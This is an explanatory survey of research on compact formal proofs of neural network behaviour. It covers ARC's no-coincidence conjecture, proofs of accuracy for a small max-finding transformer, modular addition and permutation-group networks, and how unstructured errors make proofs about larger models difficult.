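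There is little evidence so far. ARC looked at small random circuits with the property and found that the reason for it was immediately obvious in each, but that may not hold for large ones. It also proved a similar principle for random graphs with unusually many triangles, but considered that setting too simple to be informative. One critic argued that many mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that the conjecture covers only coincidences too unlikely to happen by luck in any circuit. ARC expects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

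Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. Using a standard approximation for very wide networks, they showed that different inputs give nearly independent outputs if the nonlinearity's average value is zero when its input is normally distributed. This is true of tanh, an S-shaped curve, but not of ReLU unless it is shifted down. The coincidence they proposed is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative.

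As stated, the property doesn't seem rare enough. Each input has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so about 37% of random networks should have no such input by luck, and V can't accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Requiring only half the outputs to be negative would fix this. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They say that if ARC's original conjecture is false, we should expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models.

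In 2026, ARC still didn't fully understand how to identify structure and turn it into useful advice in any non-trivial case, and it said continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Even if the conjecture were proved, researchers still wouldn't know how long the shortest proofs are for the networks that training produces. They can investigate this by training small networks, building the shortest proofs they can, and measuring how proof length grows with the size of the network and its inputs. Finding a short proof for one network shows that one exists for that network, but a failed search might only mean that nobody has found the right idea yet.

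## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest number

Formal verification takes a lot of effort even for a small target, so Gross and colleagues picked about the simplest transformer they could. It has one layer, one attention head, no MLP layer and 32 activations at each position. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. The researchers limited the lists to four numbers because they couldn't run the brute-force proof on longer ones. Gross told Filan that running the model on all 16.8 million lists takes about a minute.

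They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of all possible lists. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible lists, so a typical one gets about 13,000 wrong.

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) contrasts work like this, on a specific trained transformer, with the many recent theorems about what transformers in general cannot compute. Gross and colleagues posted 14 versions of their paper between June and December 2024, and some of the bounds changed between versions. All figures below come from the last version.

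### Which numbers the network attends to and what it copies

The output scores are a sum of contributions that reach the end of the network by three paths:

- The *attention path* determines which numbers in the list the head attends to. It gives each number an attention score, which depends on that number and on the last number in the list. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
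- The *copying path* determines what the head adds to the 64 output scores for each number it attends to.
- The *direct path* carries the last number straight to the output, bypassing the head.

Softmax is the only nonlinearity, so multiplying the weights along each path gives a 64-by-64 table. For example, row 41 of the copying table lists how much full attention to a 41 would raise or lower each output score. Two smaller tables record the effects of a number's position in the list.

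Gross and colleagues studied the tables of one network and then confirmed that the other 150 have the same patterns. The attention scores hardly depend on the last number. They rise by about 1.24 each time the attended number increases by one, and since e^1.24 is about 3.4, a 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 40. If the list contained only those two numbers, they would get about 77% and 23% of the attention. A 41 gets about 140 times as much attention as a 37.

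In the copying table, attending to a number raises the score of that same number more than any other, as long as the number is above about 6. The entries for other answers are about 22 units lower on average. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists contain nothing above 6. Entries in the direct path's table are only around 2.5 units. Position barely matters, and deleting its effect on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

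The network attends to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Many interpretability projects would end with this explanation and the statistics supporting it. To turn it into a proof, the researchers had to account for every list on which the small effects might add up to a wrong answer.

### Reducing every list to three different numbers

Gross told Filan that work on the proofs began with setting a limit on their length. For example, Gross would decide that a proof's length could grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, and then look for the most informative way to split the inputs into cases within that limit. A cubic limit allows one case for every combination of the largest number, the last number and one other number.

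Most lists contain more variety than that. In the list 7, 30, 41, 12, the largest number is 41 and the last is 12, but the list also contains 7 and 30. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network gets both 7, 7, 41, 12 and 30, 30, 41, 12 right, it must also get the original list right. They call lists like these two *pure* because they contain at most three different numbers.

The argument works by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each number in the list has a value v, which is how much it favours the wrong answer over "41" when the head copies it, and a weight w, which is e raised to its attention score. The head's total contribution is the weighted average

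Σwv / Σw

and a negative result favours "41". Suppose the 41 has weight 7 and value −20, the 12 has weight 1 and value 0, the 7 has weight 1 and value 10, and the 30 has weight 3 and value 14. (In the real networks, the 41 would have nearly all the weight.) Then the three lists come out as follows:

- 7, 7, 41, 12 gives −120/10 = −12
- 30, 30, 41, 12 gives −56/14 = −4
- 7, 30, 41, 12 gives −88/12 ≈ −7.3

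The last fraction's numerator is the average of the other two numerators, and its denominator is the average of their denominators. When the denominators are positive, such a fraction always lies between the other two. The direct path adds the same amount to all three results because the lists share their largest and last numbers. So a wrong answer can win on the mixed list only if it wins on one of the pure lists.

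Gross and colleagues call this a *convexity* argument. A simpler version would use only the fact that an average is never worse than its worst member. It could only prove an accuracy of at least 0%, because the worst case would put all the attention on a wrong number and none on the largest. The argument therefore has to include limits on how the network can distribute its attention.

A number's position has a small effect, so the researchers handle the order of the list separately. They ranked the positions by how much attention they attract and proved that the worst order keeps copies of a repeated number together in this ranking. This leaves only two orders to check. The head also copies a small amount from the positions themselves, and for this they add the worst possible value.

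The program can then count lists in bulk. Suppose the largest number is 41, the last is 12, and the other three places hold one 41 and two smaller numbers. There are 3 × 41² = 5,043 such lists, but the program only has to check the 41 numbers below 41. If the pure lists pass for the 38 numbers from 0 to 37 and fail for 38, 39 and 40, then the model is correct on every list whose two smaller numbers are among those 38, and the program adds 3 × 38² = 4,332 lists to its total. The whole task has about 179,000 cases. Each takes little work because the program calculates the five tables once and reuses them.

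This *cubic proof* shows that the average accuracy is at least 95.3%. Part of the shortfall comes from combining worst cases that can't happen together. For instance, if the direct path favours the wrong answer "50" and the copying path favours the wrong answer "44", the proof adds the two effects as if they boosted the same answer.

Checking the cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, while Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force takes 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion). Their brute-force estimate is a thousand times higher than a rough count of one operation per weight for each list. Even by the rough count, 34 million operations would run the network on only about 4,000 lists, which would prove an accuracy of 0.02%.

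The proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the list. The researchers trained further networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers and reused the same proof. It established average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The true accuracy of those networks, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%. The bound therefore gets looser as lists get longer but remains far from vacuous.

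### Proofs that are shorter than cubic

A proof shorter than cubic length can consider every pair of numbers but not every combination of three. The researchers therefore had to stop checking the third number individually, and the details of the attention pattern are useful for this.

Attending to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 units ahead. A smaller number could typically put some wrong answer ahead by about 43 units if it got as much attention as the largest. But a number one below the largest gets less than a third as much attention, which reduces the effect to about 13 units. The effect falls to about 1.1 units at three below and 0.3 at four below. So if every smaller number is at least three or four below the largest, it hardly matters which numbers they are.

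Gross and colleagues choose a minimum gap for each combination of the largest number, the last number and how many smaller numbers there are. Their proof covers only lists with at least that gap, and they assume the worst case for what the head copies from the smaller numbers. The minimum is usually between 1 and 5. In the network they studied most closely, about 6.9% of lists fall below it and count as failures. Finding the best minimum gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the proof contains only the table of gaps and the check that they work.

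The proof also has to treat the paths more separately, and doing this carelessly loses a lot of accuracy. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can look at only two of the three variables at a time. Let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Let g be 10 plus or minus 1 when y = 0, and 0 plus or minus 1 when y = 1, with z determining the sign. The simplest method is to find the smallest value of each function and add them:

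min f + min g = 0 + (−1) = −1

This lower bound is valid but poor, because f is smallest when y = 0 and g is smallest when y = 1. The true minimum is 9. The *mean plus difference* trick splits g into its average over z, which is 10 or 0 depending on y, and a remainder of plus or minus 1. The average depends only on y, so we can add it to f without considering z. The sum is 10 for both values of y. The remainder is never below −1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9, which is exact.

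If each variable has 64 values, checking every combination takes 262,144 steps, while the trick needs a few passes over 4,096 pairs. It gives a good bound when g changes a lot with y but only a little with z, and the researchers use their understanding of the network to decide where to apply it. For example, the share of attention that the largest number receives barely depends on the last number in the list. If they are wrong about this, the bound might be worse than the simple method's. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raises the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

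### Replacing tables with multiplication tables

Most of the remaining computation goes into multiplying out the weights to get the three 64-by-64 tables. A technique called *singular value decomposition* splits any table into a sum of multiplication tables, each built from two lists of numbers, and gives each one a size called its singular value. In the attention table, the first singular value is about 7,800 and the second is about 13, so the table is almost entirely one multiplication table, or *rank one*. One of its lists measures how strongly each possible last number makes the head prefer larger numbers, and its values are nearly constant. The other measures the size of the number being attended to.

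A proof can handle the main multiplication table exactly without computing all 4,096 entries. It then needs a limit on how much the leftover entries within a row can differ, again without computing the full table. Only these differences matter, because adding the same amount to every attention score in a row leaves the shares unchanged.

The researchers' best method for this is the *max row-diff trick*. Suppose a row of the product is 2 times the list (5, 4) minus 1 times the list (3, 1). The entries differ by 1 in the first list and by 2 in the second, so they differ by at most 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 in the result. The result is actually (7, 7), whose entries don't differ at all. The bound is too high because the trick ignores the signs, but the trick takes little computation because it computes the differences within each list once and reuses them for every row.

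Applying low-rank methods to the attention path gives a bound of 67.5%, and applying them to the direct path gives 63.3%. If the researchers bound the effect of the leftovers using only their largest singular value, the first bound drops to 28.4% and the second to 0.0003%, or about 57 of 16.8 million lists.

The *quadratic* treatment that needs the least computation applies the max row-diff trick to one weight matrix after another, without multiplying out any of the leftover weights. The accuracy bounds fall to around 30% because the proof has to allow for the small leftovers combining in the worst possible way.

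The 102 proof strategies are brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic proofs. Each sub-cubic proof combines one of five ways of handling the direct path with one of ten ways of handling the leftovers in the attention path, with or without the mean plus difference trick. The main strategies compare as follows, where v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the length of the list (4) and d is the number of activations at each position (32). The amounts of computation and numbers of unexplained dimensions are rounded to the nearest power of two, and the bounds are averages over the 151 networks.

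| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean plus difference | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention path | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
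| Low-rank attention and direct paths | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct paths | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

The term v²d appears in every sub-cubic proof because the researchers never found a way to handle the copying path without multiplying out its full table. They take this as a sign that they don't understand how the weights carry out the copying, even though the finished table clearly shows that copying happens.

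### How much the proofs depend on understanding

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs use more understanding. The drop in length from brute force to the cubic proof, and then to the sub-cubic proof, fits this conclusion, but the evidence is weaker among the sub-cubic proofs. The quadratic attention proof takes about 2 million operations, the same as the plain sub-cubic proof, but establishes less than half as much accuracy. Its treatment of the attention path would save work in a network with a larger vocabulary and more activations, but in a network this small, the extra understanding makes the bound worse without noticeably shortening the whole proof.

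The proofs also use less understanding of the network than one might expect. The cubic proof, for example, doesn't use the fact that larger numbers attract more attention. Gross and colleagues remark that their proofs reveal little about what the network is doing until the low-rank methods. Even those methods don't need the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of the number. The researchers could see this pattern in the singular value decomposition, but it wouldn't have shortened the proof, so they warn against expecting an automated search for compact proofs to find it. A general compressor that optimized only for short proofs might therefore leave out parts of an explanation that people would find most natural.

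The evidence that faithfulness tightens the bounds comes from comparing the 151 attention tables, which are not equally close to rank one. The ratio of the first singular value to the second measures how close each one is. For the proofs that use singular values to limit the leftovers, the best-fitting line is

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41, which means that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, so going from one standard deviation below average to one above raises the tightness by only about 0.05. This was also the type of proof with the clearest trend. For networks trained on longer lists or a larger vocabulary, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42. The relationship is real but modest, and the study tests it only for this one approximation.

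People devised all the strategies by hand. The same strategies worked on all 151 networks and on another 604 trained for longer lists or a larger vocabulary, so retraining a network didn't require a new strategy. But all these networks have the same architecture and do the same task. Gross and colleagues expect the convexity argument to carry over to other tasks in which a network has to retrieve one item from a list. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models.

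The researchers acknowledge that the proofs also led to no qualitatively new insight about the network, whose main algorithm they already knew from ordinary interpretability methods. The proofs did confirm some small details. For example, replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path must do nearly the same thing whatever the last number is.

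The network was also unusually easy to analyze. It has no MLP layer, so everything except softmax reduces to a few tables, and softmax produces weighted averages, which the convexity argument covers. An MLP layer would apply a nonlinearity to a mixture of everything that reaches it, so the researchers could no longer work out what each path does by multiplying the weights together.

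## Why nonlinear layers are hard to shorten

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) count weights to explain why MLP layers are hard to compress. Without nonlinearities, k weight matrices of size m by m multiply out to a single matrix with m² entries, but with a ReLU after each matrix, all km² weights can matter.

### How the cases multiply

A ReLU neuron is *on* if its input is positive and *off* otherwise. We can still multiply the tables together for any group of inputs that turn on the same neurons, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ such groups. The small network that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, which allows up to about 10¹⁵⁴ groups.

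Depth makes this worse because each layer can multiply the number of straight pieces in the network's output. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a layer of four neurons whose output is a zigzag with four straight pieces as its input goes from 0 to 1. Adding a second copy of the layer turns each piece into four, which makes 16, and L layers make 4ᴸ. Ten such layers have only 40 neurons but produce about a million pieces.

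Most networks have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that before training, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that typical networks also stay far below the maximum during training. These results are of limited help because the inputs to an MLP layer in a language model vary in thousands of directions rather than along one line, and a proof has to establish which cases occur before it can ignore the rest.

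Gross told Filan that multiplying out the tables is feasible even for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but that with nonlinearities in the middle, the proof has to cover all the ways they might interact. Gross agreed with Filan that this amounts to running the network on every input. A shorter proof requires a reason why many cases give the same result, and researchers have found one for two special tasks.

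### Adding numbers on a circle

Yip and colleagues studied addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Their network is a one-layer transformer whose attention heads always weight every position equally, which leaves the MLP as the only nonlinear layer. The network adds all 3,481 pairs of numbers correctly.

Earlier researchers had explained everything about such networks except the MLP layer. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes one from the other. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues confirmed what the layer does in networks with fixed attention, but they did so by running it on every input, which is no shorter than brute force.

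The network represents a number a as a point on a circle at angle ka, where k is a whole multiple of 2π/59. Adding 59 to a adds whole turns, so the wrapping around happens by itself. Attention then averages the points for the two inputs, a and b:

(cos ka + cos kb)/2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2)

The sines work the same way, so the average lies at the angle halfway between the two. The MLP layer has to double this angle to get k(a + b), the angle of the answer.

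Each neuron works mainly with one value of k and has a fixed angle, its *phase* φ. Apart from a factor that depends on the size of cos(k(a − b)/2), it computes ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]. It then multiplies this number by a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ) and adds the result to the score of each possible answer c. The key discovery, by Yip and colleagues, was the 2 in 2φ. They found that each neuron's phase on the output side is almost exactly twice its phase on the input side.

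The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its phase sets the position, and the curve's value at that phase sets the height. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ goes once around the circle. To see why, measure the angle from a new starting point, θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The first factor becomes ReLU[cos θ], and the second becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). A full turn covers the same angles wherever it starts, so the limits of the integral don't need to change. The second factor expands into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels out between positive and negative θ, which leaves

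cos(k(a + b − c)) · ∫ ReLU[cos θ] · cos 2θ dθ

and the remaining integral is ⅔ for every a, b and c. The score is therefore highest when c is the right answer. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four values of k, and a wrong answer that scores well for one of them usually scores badly for the others.

### Bounding the error of the rectangles

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so its sum only approximates the integral. To bound the error, Yip and colleagues use the fact that the curve's slope stays between -2 and 2 for any inputs. Over a rectangle of width w centred on its phase, the curve therefore differs from its height at the centre by at most w, and the rectangle's area is off by at most w²/2. They add up these errors, with allowances for rectangles that are off-centre and phases that aren't exactly doubled, to get a single bound that holds for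 every a, b and c.

Computing the bound takes one pass through the neurons. This means reading one table of weights and the list of inputs once, which takes about 69,000 operations and so meets Gross's target of roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million operations (3,481 × 512 × 128), because the layer has 512 neurons and reads 128 activations.

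The bound is loose, though, because for the four values of k, the proved bounds are 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true errors are only 3% to 5%. The bounds are therefore 10 to 16 times too high. Guessing zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks and found that in 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency on both sides. Where the integral fitted these networks well, the median bound was about 47%.

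The bounds are loose because the proof assumes that all the small errors add up, but they mostly cancel. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so the overestimates largely offset the underestimates. The researchers know which points the network samples, but not why those points give such a good approximation. Gross told Filan that this is typical. Whenever Gross got stuck on shortening a proof, it turned out that some part of the network was still not understood.

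The layer also compensates for weak signals, which the integral does not capture. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre, so the main signal is weak. A formula with this weakness fits the network's actual scores with an R² of 0.86, but a formula without it reaches 0.98. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, smaller response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. This response strengthens the right answer where the main signal is weak.

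The bound doesn't cover this response or several other small terms, so it is not yet a proof of the whole network's accuracy.

In principle, the method could work for other MLP layers. Someone would have to order the neurons so that neighbours do nearly the same thing, replace the sum over neurons with an integral, solve it, and bound the difference between the two. Yip and colleagues call this highly labour-intensive and think it needs automated tools to be of practical use. The method may also need wide layers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) consistently finds evenly spread phases when there are many neurons, while *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone doesn't always settle on one frequency.

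### Combining rearrangements

The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a *group*, which means that doing any two in sequence amounts to a single rearrangement, and each has one that undoes it. The order of the two can change the result, unlike in addition modulo 59, which is also a group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks, each with a single layer of 128 neurons, to take two rearrangements and output the combined one. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

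Two explanations of such networks already existed. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network turns each of the two rearrangements into a matrix, or table of numbers, and uses its ReLUs to multiply the matrices. The matrices come from the group's *irreducible representations*, the smallest systems of matrices that combine the way the rearrangements do. But the paper didn't explain how ReLUs could multiply matrices.

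In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed that the network eliminates answers using *cosets*, which are families of related rearrangements. For example, one neuron might be off whenever the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 2 to place 5. When the neuron is on, it raises the scores of answers without this move relative to answers with it. This explanation doesn't specify the exact weights, and many weights that fit it would make a bad network.

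Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions of single neurons were correct, and they worked out how the neurons fit together. A common version of the circuit has one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place. For example, one neuron is for the move from 2 to 5. An object makes this move if the first rearrangement sends 2 to the same place that the second sends to 5. The network has a number for each of the five places, and the neuron subtracts the number for one of these two places from the number for the other. If the object goes from 2 to 4 and then from 4 to 5, both places are 4, so the difference is zero and the neuron is off. If the difference is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves 2 to 5.

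We can now see why the right answer wins. Each possible answer consists of five moves, one from each starting place, so it depends on five differences. For the right answer, all five are zero and nothing lowers its score. For a wrong answer, some aren't zero, as long as the five places have different numbers. The differences still add up to zero, because each place appears once on each side of the subtraction. At least one must therefore be positive, which lowers the wrong answer's score.

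Geometrically, the five places are evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement permutes the points. Networks can also use other sets of points. The number of points required explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

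### Turning the rival explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealized network, which follows their explanation exactly, and calculates a limit on how far the real network can differ from it. In the idealized network, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs, and running the idealized network on one pair gives that margin. If the margin is 10 units and the real network's scores on a given pair can each differ from the ideal by at most 4, a wrong answer can gain at most 8 units on the right one, so the real network must be right on that pair.

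Gross told Filan that nearly all of the work in such a proof goes into accounting for the gap between the ideal and the real network. The program still computes how strongly the neurons respond to every pair, but it doesn't have to compute 120 output scores for each one. In theory, the amount of computation then grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. In practice, the proof took 0.75 seconds, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took.

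The proof established at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was only 50.4%, because nearly all the bounds were close to either 100% or 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that another 45 didn't fit the explanation. Some of these lacked neurons for certain combinations of points, and others didn't use the same numbers for the places throughout. The average bound for the 55 that did fit was 91.7%.

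A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. It had to assume the worst case for everything the explanation left open, and the possible error was always larger than the margin. The matrix explanation didn't lead to a useful proof either, because it treats the ReLUs as a black box.

Ordinary experiments had not shown which explanation was right. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by altering the network, for example by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which improved its performance. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53, where the coset explanation can't be right because 53 is prime and the group has no smaller subgroups except the trivial one. The effects all went in the same direction as before, so the experiments were weak evidence for the coset explanation.

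But a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset proof might be more pessimistic than necessary, and that the explanation gets some things right.

A program found the points and labeled the neurons in each network, so people didn't have to study the networks one by one. One step was unreliable enough that the researchers ran the program several times and kept the best result. The same method gave useful bounds on accuracy for two other groups, but the explanation didn't fit 48% of the networks for one group and 78% for the other. The researchers also tried to bound the networks' confidence in their answers, but got no meaningful bounds.

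### Would symmetry help with language?

In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves something the same, such as turning a square by 90 degrees. Gross uses the word more broadly, for differences between inputs that don't matter and for cases that work the same way. The proof for modular addition uses both. Changing a, b and c only shifts the starting point on the circle, which doesn't affect the remaining integral, so one calculation covers all 205,379 combinations. In the group networks, renaming the middle places serves the same purpose as shifting the starting point.

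Gross added that the argument hardly depends on the nonlinearity, as long as the remaining integral is positive. This fits a result in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, where a trained network kept working perfectly after the researchers replaced its ReLU with any of a wide range of other functions.

Filan objected that symmetry in these networks is unsurprising, because group theory is the study of symmetry, and that language doesn't seem nearly as symmetric. Gross answered that language has synonyms, which a network should treat alike. More generally, a network can only handle new inputs correctly if it treats them like inputs it has already seen. Gross hoped to find such groupings in language models by looking at which features interact at each neuron.

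Language does have some mathematical symmetry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. It proves that this makes simple word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle. Language models also arrange them this way. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to any finite group and predicts the same kind of representations that Chughtai and colleagues found. These results concern how models represent words, but they don't cover what MLP layers do with them.

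Synonyms are less promising. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attack on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, that swaps one word for a synonym. Only three of the eight strongest features at a later word remained, and all four that related to biology disappeared. The researchers were looking for a harmful case, so most synonyms may be fine, but a worst-case proof has to cover the harmful ones too.

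Symmetry in language is also usually inexact, unlike the symmetry in the two toy tasks. "Big" and "large" are interchangeable before "house" but not before "brother", and a proof would have to handle each exception separately. Even if every one of 50,000 tokens had an exact synonym, merging each pair would reduce the number of possible 1,000-token inputs from about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ to about 10⁴³⁹⁸, which is still too many to check. The circle works much better because one symmetry covers every input at once.

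Exact symmetry in the task doesn't guarantee a proof either, since nearly half of the networks trained on rearrangements didn't fit the explanation. Gross doesn't expect compact proofs about deployed language models unless developers retrain them to be easier to interpret. Otherwise, Gross thinks a proof could do little more than run the model and merge a few nearly identical inputs.

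## Errors without visible structure, and guarantees weaker than proof

Gross and colleagues found that the completely linear parts of a network, like the nonlinear layers, can be an obstacle to compact proofs. An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, and what it leaves out is called *structureless error* if nobody can find a pattern in it. These errors are usually tiny, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them, and that worst case grows with every matrix the computation passes through.

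### How small errors multiply

Suppose we multiply together four 32-by-32 matrices of random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of 1/32. A common measure of a matrix's size is its *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each matrix has 1,024 entries with an average square of 1/32, so its norm is about √32, or 5.7. Multiplying it by another such matrix leaves the norm roughly unchanged, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the product of all four also has a norm of about 5.7.

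Someone who knows only the four norms can bound the norm of the product by multiplying them, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. This gives a bound of (√32)⁴ = 1,024, about 180 times the true norm. Each further matrix multiplies the bound by another 5.7 but doesn't change the true norm, so with ten matrices the bound is nearly six million times the true norm.

The rule can't be improved, because some matrices reach the bound. If every entry of all four matrices is exactly 1/√32, each norm is still 5.7, but nothing cancels and the product has a norm of 1,024. A proof has to rule out cases like this, which takes more information about the matrices than their norms. If the matrices have a pattern, the proof may be able to use it. If they look like noise, multiplying them may be the only sure way to show that the terms cancel.

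### The leftovers in the toy transformer

The first two singular values of the toy transformer's attention table are near 7,800 and 13, so the table is almost exactly one multiplication table. But it is the product of four weight matrices, and a proof that avoids computing that product has to work from the matrices separately. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into one or two simple parts and a leftover. Multiplying out the splits gives 36 terms. In 35 of them at least one factor is simple, so the proof can calculate them exactly with little computation. The last term is the product of the four leftovers.

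This term matters only through how much its entries differ within a row. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the largest such difference is 1.85. On the same scale, the attention score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. (The network divides scores by √32 before it applies softmax, which turns the 7 into the 1.24 given earlier.) So the leftovers shift attention by about a quarter of one step at most. The proof can't use the 1.85 without multiplying everything out, and the cheaper ways of bounding it vary enormously:

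| Method | Bound on the difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (true value) | 1.85 |
| Multiply the four leftovers into two matrices, then use the max row-diff trick | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest singular values of the four leftovers | 43 |
| Use the max row-diff trick on one matrix after another | 97 |
| Multiply together the Frobenius norms of the four leftovers | 2,732 |

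The last bound, 2,732, is useless because the attention scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so an error that large could cancel the network's entire preference for larger numbers. With a bound of 97, we can prove which of two numbers gets more attention only if they are at least 14 apart. Using the bound of 97 instead of 5.67 lowers the accuracy we can prove for the same network from 64% to 29%.

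The researchers also checked whether the leftovers were noise. They replaced the entries with random numbers of the same spread 100 times, and the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors were larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest that training left these errors in place because a large maximum usually beats the runner-up by a wide margin, so a little noise does less harm there.

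What looked like noise had some structure, which made the error larger. Assuming pure randomness would have underestimated the error by 29%. The proof that handled each matrix separately overestimated it by a factor of more than 50.

Gross and colleagues suspect that this problem is common, and that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

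### Ways to shrink the worst case

The surest remedy is to multiply the matrices out, because the result then includes every cancellation, but this makes the proof longer. The toy transformer's attention table has only 4,096 entries, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries for each attention head. The method also works only up to the first nonlinearity.

Developers could instead change the network, either by training it further with a penalty on the leftovers or by deleting the leftovers and training the rest to compensate. Because the norms multiply, shrinking each of the four matrices in the random example to 27% of its size lowers the bound by a factor of 180. But the proof then covers only the new network, and anything useful in the leftovers is gone. That hardly matters for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but a language model's leftovers might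 include thousands of memorized facts.

Some errors come from the way networks store features. A network can represent far more features than it has activations by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, but then reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps usually add up to about 10/64, or 0.16 of the signal, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. In the worst case, the overlaps all have the same sign and add up to 100/64, which is more than the signal.

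With random directions, a proof has to compute every overlap separately, and a million features form 500 billion pairs. Directions that follow a formula would avoid this. In four dimensions, for example, one can take the four axes together with these:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Any two of the eight directions overlap by 0 or ½, ignoring the sign. Similar constructions exist in higher dimensions, where one short argument covers all the pairs. The formula also gives the signs, so a proof could work out which overlaps cancel. But training chooses a network's directions, so someone would have to set them before training, or move them afterwards and repair the damage. The network could then no longer freely place related features near each other, as language models do with the months of the year.

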